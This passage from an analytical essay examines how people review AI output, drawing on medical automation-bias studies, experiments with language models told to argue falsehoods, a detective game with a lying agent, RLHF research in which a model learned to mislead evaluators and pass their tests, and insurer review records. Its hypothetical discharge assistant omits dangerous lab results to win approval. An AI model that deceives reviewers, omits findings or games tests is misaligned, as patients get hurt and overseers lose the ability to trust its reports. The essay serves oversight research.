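Other studies suggest that explanations often do little to improve accuracy, or increase people's trust in AI without good reason. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when an explanation was added, but this further gain was not statistically significant. Bokov and colleagues mention another study in which explanations that contained errors made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which lay people reported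 more trust in an AI's answers when these came with citations, even random ones.

An explanation can help a reviewer reject bad advice only if it looks worse when the advice is wrong. In Chanda's experiment, the passages often did look worse when the advice was wrong, and physicians made good use of the difference. An explanation that sounds equally convincing whether the advice is right or wrong mainly raises the reviewer's confidence.

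### When the system misses something

In most of these experiments, the system states something false. The assistant's failure to mention the potassium result is different. Automation researchers call it an error of commission when people act on wrong advice, and an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of the second kind. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. The cancers were visible in the images, but the absence of a mark seems to have reassured the readers.

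The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. A much larger Swedish trial, MASAI, had a more reassuring result. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. If AI support had led readers to overlook many more cancers, more should have come to light before the women's next screening. Sánchez reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without.

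The two findings are compatible because MASAI measured the overall result, and the extra cancers that readers found because of the AI could have outweighed any they missed because of it. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs that overall result, but the eye-tracking study, or a larger version of it, is needed to learn whether readers notice what the system leaves out.

### Why some studies find little harm

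Two pathology studies from 2026 seem to contradict the more pessimistic findings. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology professionals estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI system. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, but in about 7 per cent of the AI-aided decisions, a participant who had been right without the AI was wrong after seeing its wrong estimate.

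Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, ran a randomised crossover trial of PulmoFoundation. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases with and without its help, at least four weeks apart. Accuracy was 83.2 per cent without the AI and 91.7 per cent with it. Pathologists were right without the AI but wrong with it in only 32 of 5,264 paired observations (0.6 per cent).

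Both percentages are shares of all decisions, including the many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. PulmoFoundation was wrong in only 120 observations. The final diagnosis was correct in 26 of these (21.7 per cent) and matched the AI's mistake in 93. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so the AI's mistake did not replace a correct diagnosis.

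That leaves 12 observations in which wrong advice led a pathologist to abandon a correct diagnosis. Pathologists could have been right unaided in at most 39 of the 120 observations, so wrong advice changed a correct judgment in at least 31 per cent of the cases where they were right unaided. The equivalent figure for Chanda's physicians is 35 per cent.

| | Chanda and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Rosbach and colleagues |
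|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided decisions | 736 | 5,264 | 560 |
| Right answers lost to wrong advice | 17 | 12 | 38 |
| As a share of all decisions | 2.3% | 0.2% | 6.8% |
| As a share of cases where the person was right and the AI wrong | 35% | at least 31% | – |

The harm in the PulmoFoundation trial was small mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. Pathologists' corrections contributed less, if anything. An honest, accurate system therefore does little damage in a hospital even when review is weak, but a hospital can't count on this if the system's accuracy depends on whether it predicts that its output will be checked.

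The comparison is limited because the pathologists made their two diagnoses weeks apart, and people sometimes judge the same slide differently on different days. In 20 of the 32 diagnoses that went from right to wrong, the pathologist did not adopt a mistake by the AI, so some of the other 12 may also have been ordinary inconsistency.

The trial also confirms that errors can cluster in difficult cases without any strategy, as assumed in the earlier arithmetic. The pathologists were right 83 per cent of the time overall, but in the 120 observations where the AI failed, they were wrong unaided in at least 81, or about two thirds. They were therefore least able to correct the AI when it was wrong.

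However, people also fail to follow AI advice that is correct. By the same counts, the PulmoFoundation pathologists gave a wrong diagnosis more than 300 times when the AI on the screen was right, over three times as often as they repeated its mistakes. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on difficult cases and those without it scored 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. A hospital can therefore solve only part of the problem by telling staff to be suspicious.

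Reviewers also do better on some tasks than others. *Black Box Warning* (2023), an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. They presumably rejected it in the rest, which would be far better than Dratsch's radiologists did. A clinician can compare that diagnosis directly with the tracing. Even so, one patient in ten received unnecessary drugs.

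### Workload, vigilance and rare errors

A nurse on a busy ward has less time and more distractions than most participants in these experiments. Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure by giving participants a ten-second countdown for half the images. Wrong advice overturned right answers in 19 of 280 decisions with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. But the resulting mistakes were larger under time pressure, with estimates missing the true percentage of tumour cells by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without the countdown.

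With only 19 cases on each side, that difference could be partly chance. There is firmer evidence that participants moved closer to the AI's estimate when time was short, a change that was statistically significant across all the images. Rosbach and colleagues note that in practice pathologists are short of time because of their caseload, not a running clock, so the countdown may not reproduce the effects of fatigue by the end of a shift. They also describe earlier research on time pressure as mixed, with some studies finding more reliance on automation and others less.

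Older human-factors research explains why workload should matter. Skitka and colleagues, who studied automation in aviation, argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to process all the information they have. *Black Box Warning* applies their argument to doctors, who may accept an output at face value because checking it takes effort. Much of the early evidence came from people doing several tasks at once, but Rosbach and colleagues cite research that also found automation bias in single tasks, possibly because the output was hard to verify. They also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent.

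Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, also declines. Sánchez lists fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads among the causes. Routine use of AI may erode the underlying skill as well. In four Polish endoscopy centres, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas (a type of growth) in 28.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent of those performed without AI in the three months after. The study only compared two periods, so differences in patients or the time of year might explain the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, a reviewer could likewise become less able to judge cases independently the longer she works with the system.

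Most of the experiments also made errors far more common than a hospital would tolerate. CORA was wrong in one decision in eight, Dratsch's suggestions were wrong in three of every ten test cases, and the altered ChatGPT recommendations were wrong in half. Reader studies in screening often make the disease more common than it is in practice, too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used one mammogram with cancer for every healthy one, whereas MASAI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI support.

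Caruso and colleagues found that people are more reluctant to report targets when they are rare. A reviewer who sees one wrong summary in a hundred will therefore probably object less readily than a participant who sees one in three. But none of the experiments with wrong AI advice described here varied the error rate for the same reviewers, so the size of this effect on a ward is unknown.

### If the errors were chosen to pass

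A system that had learned which errors get approved would present a different mixture of errors from CORA's. When CORA gave a wrong answer to a physician who already had the right one, about half the time it came with a passage that seemed to support it. If all of these wrong answers had come with such a passage, and physicians had responded as they did to the ones that did, they would have kept their right answers in about 35 per cent of cases instead of 65. If four in five had, the figure would be about 46 per cent. These figures are illustrations based on small numbers, and they assume that the passages caused the physicians to defer.

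The errors would probably also be harder to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to corroborate independently. The advanced residents could reject an estimate that was wildly inconsistent with the findings beside it. A system that adapted to them would have reason to avoid such contradictions, by making its false estimates smaller or by describing the findings to fit them.

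The second possibility removes a protection that participants had in nearly all of these experiments, which was that they could examine the evidence themselves. Chanda's physicians read the case and committed to an answer before they saw CORA's. Dratsch's radiologists had the mammogram, and the PulmoFoundation pathologists had the slides. The discharge nurse forms her first impression from the assistant's summary. If the summary omits the potassium result, she may never reach a correct judgment in the first place. The measured rates of resistance to wrong advice do not apply to her, because they count only people who were right to begin with.

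Some differences favour the reviewer. Participants in several of the experiments had no particular reason to expect wrong advice, and those in Dratsch's study had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. A nurse who knows that an assistant may leave out unwelcome results can look for that fault. A reviewer may also be able to check a false answer, however well the system presents it. Chanda and colleagues observe that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers, so a physician with enough time and the full text could in principle have found that the support was missing.

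Review may also prevent errors that it never detects, because training a system on nurses' approvals makes it less likely to make the kinds of errors they catch. Giving nurses more information to check against therefore leaves such a system fewer ways to mislead them, even if they catch no more errors than before.

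## Experiments with systems that mislead

In the experiments on automation bias, nobody had designed the wrong advice to convince the person reading it. Other researchers have instructed language models to argue for wrong answers, or trained them on a substitute for human approval, and then counted how often people accepted the result. People resisted falsehoods best on subjects they felt sure about, and did much worse when they had only the system's words to judge by. Those who realised that a system was unreliable did not work out whether it was mistaken or lying.

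### An adviser that was always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied whether people learn to distrust an adviser that keeps giving them wrong answers. Students first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. In one, they had to say on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-ten size. The answer is day nine, not day five. Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each.

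The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to say false things. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. The researchers told the students in the instructions that the adviser might be wrong and asked them to think critically.

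In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. An adviser that had been wrong in the first four conversations still persuaded 61 per cent of its students in the fifth. However, the last question was one the student had felt unsure about, and the researchers estimated that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. The adviser was also right on that question for about half of the students, so switching was not always a mistake. Students did become more wary of this adviser over the first four questions, which they felt sure about. The share who gave in when it disagreed with them fell from 56 to 35 per cent.

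Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. The adviser that had always been wrong now persuaded 89 per cent of them, and the one that had always been right persuaded 90 per cent. The students rated the wrong adviser as more often incorrect (4.0 on a seven-point scale, against 3.0), but this did not change what they did.

These students may have had no firm opinion to defend, so in Experiment 3 the last question was one that the student had already answered correctly with great confidence (95 per cent on average), and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not. About half of the students had conversations with the adviser, and the rest saw only a one-line hint. Among students who had conversations and saw the correct answers, the adviser overturned the right answer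 in 67 per cent of cases when its record was helpful and 21 per cent when it was unhelpful. Among those who had conversations but did not see the correct answers, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

| Last question | Correct answers shown | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
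| Student unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student sure and right (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Student sure and right (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

*Share of people who adopted the AI adviser's answer in the last conversation.*

Outcome feedback clearly helped students against an adviser that was always wrong, but the third row of the table suggests that it can also make students easier to mislead. When the adviser had been right four times and then argued for a falsehood, it succeeded more often with students who had seen the correct answers (67 per cent) than with those who had not (38 per cent). The feedback had given students reason to trust the adviser just before the adviser misled them. In Experiments 1 and 2 the corresponding figures were 95 and 90 per cent, too close to the maximum to show much of a difference.

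A discharge assistant that misleads the nurse in one summary out of a hundred has a record much more like the helpful adviser's. If she learned how every patient fared, she would mostly find that the assistant was right. Feedback on outcomes may therefore protect reviewers well against a system that often misleads them but make them more vulnerable to one that rarely does.

### Mistaken or deceptive

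After Experiment 1, students who had the always-wrong adviser estimated how often it had been wrong at 5.6 out of 7, so they had noticed. They rated two possible explanations almost equally, giving 5.7 to the adviser having made errors or had incorrect information, and 5.9 to somebody having instructed it to argue for incorrect answers. Only the second was true, since the model could answer the questions correctly when asked to. Students with the other two advisers also rated the two explanations almost equally.

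Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling ignorance from malice. The ratings support this somewhat loosely, because students rated the two explanations on separate scales. They could reasonably agree with both, and nobody asked them to choose. On the other hand, the consent form had warned the students that the study involved some deception, a hint that a real reviewer would lack.

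The confusion is understandable, because an incompetent system and a misleading one can produce identical outputs. Four wrong answers in a row are some evidence against pure guessing, since a guesser would get all four wrong only one time in 16. But an adviser with consistent misconceptions could also give four wrong answers, especially since the researchers had picked questions that people often get wrong.

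Students in Experiment 2 who received no feedback rated the always-wrong adviser as less likely to have made errors than the adviser that was wrong half the time (4.1 versus 4.9), and their ratings of deceptiveness did not differ significantly. In Experiment 3, however, students who had conversations without feedback did rate deceptiveness differently depending on the adviser's record, though their ratings of mistakenness did not differ reliably. Some people may therefore detect signs of intent to deceive, but the experiments do not show that they can do so consistently.

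If the nurse reports that the assistant makes mistakes, the software company will probably try to make it read laboratory results more accurately. That would be the wrong repair if the assistant already reads the results correctly but leaves them out, and it would still pass every test of reading accuracy.

### Where the truth had an advantage

In the first conversation, before the adviser had any record, true claims persuaded 84 per cent of the students who disagreed, compared with 57 per cent for false claims. Jones and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis that pooled Experiments 1 and 2. The difference makes sense because the students felt sure about the early questions, and those who were right had some knowledge to test the argument against. True claims lost their advantage on the last question, where the students were unsure.

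An analysis of 677 conversations from all four experiments found the same pattern. For people who were 50 per cent confident in their initial answer, a true claim was only about one percentage point more persuasive than a false one. At 90 per cent confidence, the gap was about 17 points. Most of that gap came from confident people whose initial answer was correct, but the statistical model predicts that the adviser would still talk 60 per cent of them out of that answer.

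Conversation seems to have helped people recognise falsehoods. In the early questions of Experiment 3, among students without feedback, conversation won over 81 per cent of those who disagreed when the adviser's claim was true and 48 per cent when it was false. When the adviser gave only a one-line hint with no reasons, the figures were 25 and 32 per cent. Unlike a bare answer, an argument can contain a step that the reader knows to be wrong. This favours giving reviewers reasons and letting them ask questions. But conversation was also more persuasive overall. On the last question, where the adviser was always wrong, it persuaded people in 42 per cent of conversations and with 17 per cent of hints.

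Newer models may weaken this protection. GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned a false position, particularly when a student resisted. Experiment 4 used GPT-5 instead, which did not concede in any of 702 conversations. The experiment also left out the questions on which a false answer was hardest to defend, but on the remaining questions GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6 per cent of the conversations where it defended a falsehood.

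Experiment 4 also compared GPT-5 with human advisers. On the last question, human advisers persuaded people much more often when defending the truth (65 per cent) than when defending a falsehood (33 per cent). For GPT-5, the figures were 78 and 63 per cent. The difference between the two kinds of adviser was not statistically significant, so it remains uncertain whether AI-written falsehoods are harder to recognise than those made up by people.

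These experiments are much less informative about omissions. When the models argued for a wrong answer, 94 per cent of their conversations contained a false statement. Only 51 of all 3,563 conversations, with human and AI advisers, were misleading without also containing a false statement. The missing potassium result belongs to this rare type. Jones and colleagues report one sign that it may be hard to catch. When two of the researchers classified conversations independently, they agreed less about which contained misleading statements than about anything else, even though they could look up the right answers.

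### Questioning two suspects

Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) let visitors at an Italian science festival play *RogueAI*, a detective game in which they questioned two AI agents, one of which had permission to lie. Players knew from the start that they were looking for a deceiver. In one scenario, the two agents were suspected of sending an offensive message from a festival's email account. Players could ask each agent up to four questions before deciding which one to shut off. Both agents ran on GPT-4.1.

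Players identified the deceptive agent in 235 of 415 sessions, or 56.6 per cent, where guessing would have given 50 per cent. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 52 to 61 per cent if every session counts as independent. But the advantage is small. In signal detection theory, this success rate in a choice between two suspects corresponds to a sensitivity, d′, of about 0.24 (√2 × z(0.566)). A reviewer with that sensitivity who judged agents one at a time and caught half of the deceivers would also accuse about 41 per cent of the honest agents.

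Asking more questions did not clearly improve accuracy, and players who used all eight were right 56.4 per cent of the time. Tactics that a careful reviewer might try did not help either. Players who asked about specific facts, such as times and access logs, did slightly worse than those who didn't (52.8 against 59.5 per cent). So did players who accused an agent directly (50.6 against 60.2 per cent), perhaps because they had already made up their minds. Players chose their own tactics, so the tactics may not have caused the errors. But factual questions were unlikely to help here, because players had no access log of their own and could only compare one agent's story with the other's.

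The deceptive agent hedged in 29.8 per cent of its answers, against 16.6 per cent for the truthful agent, and asked the player a question in return three times as often. A simple statistical program that used these habits, along with answer length and ellipses, correctly identified the deceiver 75.6 per cent of the time. Candussio and colleagues think that players looked for faults in what the agents claimed and overlooked how they said it.

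Teaching nurses to watch for hedging may not work. The program learned from sessions in which the researchers knew which agent was lying, and a hospital has no such collection of labelled summaries. The habits may also be specific to GPT-4.1 playing a suspect in Italian. If nurses began rejecting summaries that hedged, an assistant trained on their approvals would learn to hedge less, so this kind of cue would probably become less reliable once reviewers acted on it.

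### Training without an instruction to lie

In both of these experiments, the researchers told the model to deceive or allowed it to. Wen and colleagues gave no such instruction in their 2024 study, which was for some time the main experimental evidence that training on approval could mislead real people. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points in one reading set-up and by 18.3 in programming. In the other reading set-up, which used a reward model based on the public's preferences between chatbots, it rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent.

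The evaluators had a reason to try hard, since they earned more for correct judgments. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The programming results also show how a model can adapt to a reviewer's methods. A pilot study had found that people checked programs with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, some of its faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first one.

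In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, while the original model's passed 58.3 per cent. Yet only the trained model's program passed the evaluator's tests. The trained model's faulty programs were more tangled and had fewer of the common errors that people look for first, so evaluators had to rely more on tests that the model could pass.

Later work has cast more doubt on the reading result than on the programming one. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report on ICLR Blogposts, a site for commentary on machine-learning research, that besides the missing passages in the reading experiment, the training program cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions. This may have rewarded dense code that people find hard to read. But in another version of their critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead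 Humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming effect.

That version also includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that cutting off long texts is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still do it. They also say they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document, as is the case in many workplaces. But the critics point out that the original paper never mentioned withholding the passages and presented the training as standard practice.

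While repeating the reading experiment, the critics noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had published already chose B in 88.5 per cent of cases, which they had not known. Counting the answers exposes this pattern, which someone judging one well-argued answer at a time could easily miss.

### Deceptive explanations and altered scans

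A reviewer who cannot check a fact may still be able to check the reasoning. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this in an online experiment with 1,192 people, reported in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. Each participant rated whether 20 news headlines or trivia statements were true and could revise each rating after seeing an AI system's verdict. About half saw only the verdict, such as "This is FALSE", and the others also saw an explanation. Roughly half of the explanations were deceptive.

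Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than wrong verdicts without reasons did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations. Doing well on a test of reflective thinking, or trusting AI less, did not necessarily protect people. Deceptive explanations had less effect when their reasons did not support their verdicts, because participants found them less credible. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) report the same result in the later conference version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*.

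Checking the logic would not have helped the discharge nurse, because the reasons in the summary support sending the patient home and only the missing result undermines them. The physicians in Chanda's experiment had similar difficulty when a passage seemed to support CORA's wrong answer.

The experiment's explanations came from GPT-3, an old model, and the researchers selected the best of them, so the results show what well-made deception can do, not how often a system would produce it. One printed example also appears to have its labels reversed. It labels the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. If the analysis used the same labels, it counted correct belief in that explanation as a mistake. This was only one of 28 trivia items, and the headlines were a separate set,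 so any labeling error here could hardly account for the overall result.

In 2019, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues used AI to add signs of cancer to some lung scans and remove them from others, then showed the scans to three radiologists. Before the radiologists knew about the tampering, they diagnosed cancer in 99 per cent of the scans with added tumours and judged 94 per cent of the scans with removed tumours healthy. After a warning, the additions still misled them in 60 per cent of cases and the removals in 87 per cent. The warning may have helped much less against removals because radiologists can examine a suspicious tumour but not one that has been removed. The study had only three readers, and it tested a security threat from an outside attacker rather than an AI system that misleads its overseers.

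### From students and players to professional reviewers

Most of these participants were students, festival visitors or people recruited online. They worked on puzzles for a few minutes, and their mistakes harmed nobody. In 2024, Anthropic also tested whether AI models could steer people's decisions. None of this work involved professional reviewers with a legal duty, so the percentages are not estimates for a hospital ward.

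Expertise should help, because people who were sure of a correct answer were harder to mislead. A nurse who sees a potassium level of 6.1 described as harmless will probably object. But she can't use her training to work out what this patient's level actually is, whereas the students could at least work out the answer about the sourdough starter for themselves.

The nurse also has records, which most of the participants lacked. Jones and colleagues told students not to use outside sources and excluded those who admitted doing so, so their results understate how well a nurse who checks the laboratory file would do. Wen's evaluators are a better comparison because they could search the passage or run the program, and they still accepted many wrong answers. They had only three minutes for a passage of several thousand words, but a nurse with forty patients may have no more time for each record,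 which is likely to be longer and less orderly.

Higher stakes could make people either harder or easier to mislead. A nurse has far more reason to avoid a mistake than a student earning course credit, and she may refuse to let an assistant talk her out of a worry. But she also has reasons to approve, such as a full ward and a patient who wants to go home. Wen and colleagues paid for accuracy, which at least shows that a modest incentive was not enough.

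It is less clear how the use of instructed deception affects the comparison. The models in these experiments often made plainly false statements, whereas a system shaped by its reviewers' approvals might learn to avoid whatever they catch. Wen and colleagues found a related difference when they tested a detection method based on a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the model Wen and colleagues had trained themselves. This tested software rather than people, but it suggests that success against planted deception is weak evidence of success against deception that training produces by accident.

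Instructing a system to deceive could also exaggerate the danger. The adviser in Jones's experiments was instructed to win every argument, but an ordinary assistant has no such instruction and does not defend a summary after writing it. If the nurse asks for the potassium value, the assistant may simply provide it.

Learning how cases turned out is the advantage that real reviewers seem most likely to have, and the experiments suggest that they need it. But the students learned the right answer to every question within seconds. Suppose a nurse reads 40 summaries a day, 1 per cent of them are misleading, and she eventually hears what happened to about one in ten of the patients concerned. She would learn of one misleading summary every 25 working days, so she would need 100 working days to learn of four errors, the number a student saw in one sitting. By then she would have read about 4,000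 summaries, nearly all of which had given her no reason to doubt the assistant.

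## Records of mandated review in practice

Most participants in the experiments judged a few dozen cases at most. Doctors at American health insurers and clerks in Polish job centres have reviewed thousands of automated results at work, and records show how quickly some of them worked and how rarely others disagreed with the results. None of these systems is known to have adapted its output to its reviewers, and some follow fixed rules and could not have done so. The records are therefore evidence of how much scrutiny a misleading system would face, but not of whether reviewers would notice that it was misleading.

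### Refusals signed in batches

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported from internal documents that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

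The software, PxDx, compares each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it, and flags any mismatch. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases. The company said it was "incorrect" that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews take place after treatment, so they affect who pays, not who receives care. Cigna argued in court that the lawsuits rest on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of the process, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

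In one case, Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency, telling the patient, Nick van Terheyden, that the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found the test justified. The diagnosis was in the file available to the first Cigna doctor, who did not open it, so a misleading summary would have made no difference to that doctor's decision.

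The lawsuit over PxDx has moved slowly. In spring 2025 a federal judge in California allowed claims for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in members' interests) to proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes this decision to Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, lists two of the six named plaintiffs. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to let them represent 3 million people.

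### Staff with reasons not to object

At UnitedHealth, another large insurer, the dispute is about whether staff were free to disagree with a prediction. Its nH Predict tool estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* relays a report by the health news site STAT that managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the projected days. For a 20-day stay, that is about five hours. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article critical of the insurers in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

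UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide. If the reported target did apply, close agreement between the tool and the staff would not be evidence of the tool's accuracy, because management had demanded the agreement.

The plaintiffs may soon have better evidence on this point. In *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about the evaluation, pay and discipline of staff who recommend care after a hospital stay, along with its internal AI Review Board's records on nH Predict. The judge cited a Senate investigation which found that the company's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the subsidiary that runs the tool, in 2019. The rate alone does not show how many refusals were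 wrong.

The case has not reached trial. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the plaintiffs can represent a class. In August the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

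Polish job centres are a rare case in which an override rate has been published. From 2014 they used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help each person could apply for. The system used 24 pieces of information, some of them from an interview in which a clerk matched each answer to a fixed list. Clerks could refuse the result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics indicating that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. It attributes the low rate mainly to clerks' lack of time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

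These clerks' 99 per cent acceptance rate overstated their agreement with the system. In an official evaluation, 80 per cent of local job centres concluded that the system should change, and 44 per cent found it useless in their daily work. Their objections may have gone beyond the classifications, since the centres had little to offer people in the lowest group. Even so, a manager who looked only at the override rate would have concluded that staff were content.

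The override rate may also understate the clerks' influence. Practice varied between offices, and clerks sometimes adjusted decisions to suit what the unemployed person expected. Clerks could change the result without recording an override by selecting a different listed answer during the interview.

Outsiders could not easily check whether the classifications were right. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that presenting the reform as technical and scientific helped justify keeping the rules secret. Panoptykon, a digital rights organisation, had to use freedom of information law and go to court before it could publish the interview questions and scoring rules. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, note that because access is restricted, it is often unknown whether the statistical models behind such decisions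 use reliable data.

The national audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against it on the narrower ground that parliament, not the government, should have specified what data it used. Clerks already had the power to override the system, but the audit and the court ruling led the government to decide to abolish it by the end of 2019.

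### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and drug interactions. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians override between 49 and 96 per cent of these alerts.

Many of these dismissals are sensible. A doctor may see the same interaction warning every time she renews two drugs that her patient has taken together safely for years. But if 95 of every 100 warnings are irrelevant, she can learn to close them all unread, including the five that matter. The override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether doctors used independent judgment when they dismissed warnings, or whether they agreed with the warnings they followed.

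A system could mislead reviewers without omitting anything, because they tend to ignore warnings that appear too often. For example, a hospital's discharge assistant could list 30 cautions below every summary and put a potassium result of 6.1 at number 17. A nurse might stop reading the lists after a week, but the hospital's records would still show that the assistant disclosed the result. Separate displays of abnormal laboratory values carry a similar risk if they flag every value slightly outside the normal range.

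### What an approval log leaves open

Suppose a nurse reviews 10,000 discharge recommendations and rejects 100, all of them rightly. At least three different situations could produce that record.

| | Accurate assistant | Inattentive nurse | Misleading assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recommendations | 110 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rejected by the nurse | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unsafe discharges approved | 10 | 900 | 900 |

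The hospital's log shows 100 rejections for each nurse. The inattentive nurse seldom reads her summaries, which mention the worrying results. The nurse with the misleading assistant reads every summary carefully, but 900 of them leave out the result that should have led her to reject the case.

Only information from outside the review reveals the unsafe discharges. If the hospital follows up its patients, it can distinguish the accurate assistant from the other two situations. It still can't tell whether the nurse was inattentive or the assistant omitted results, because 900 patients are in danger either way. Review times help a little. A nurse who spends two seconds per summary is clearly not reading, but one who spends three minutes may be reading or doing something else. To find out which situation it faces, the hospital would have to check whether the summaries for the discharges that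 went wrong had mentioned the results, and any omission it found could still be an honest error.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Following up cases is much harder in some fields than in others, and it often reveals only one kind of mistake.

| Decision | What may come to light | What usually stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Defaults on loans the bank granted, after months or years | Whether the people it refused would have repaid |
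| Hiring | How well the people hired perform, in their managers' opinion | How well rejected applicants would have performed |
| Benefits and insurance | Refusals that people successfully appeal | Wrongful refusals that nobody contests |
| Medicine | Readmissions and deaths, sometimes within days | Harm that another hospital treats, or that doctors attribute to the illness |

A bank will eventually notice if a system persuades its loan officers to lend to people who can't repay. If the system persuades them to refuse people who would have repaid, the bank loses business but sees no defaults from those refusals, and its loan book may look healthier. It could discover these errors only by lending to some applicants it would normally refuse. Outcome feedback helped students resist a consistently wrong adviser, but a loan officer gets no feedback on most of her refusals.

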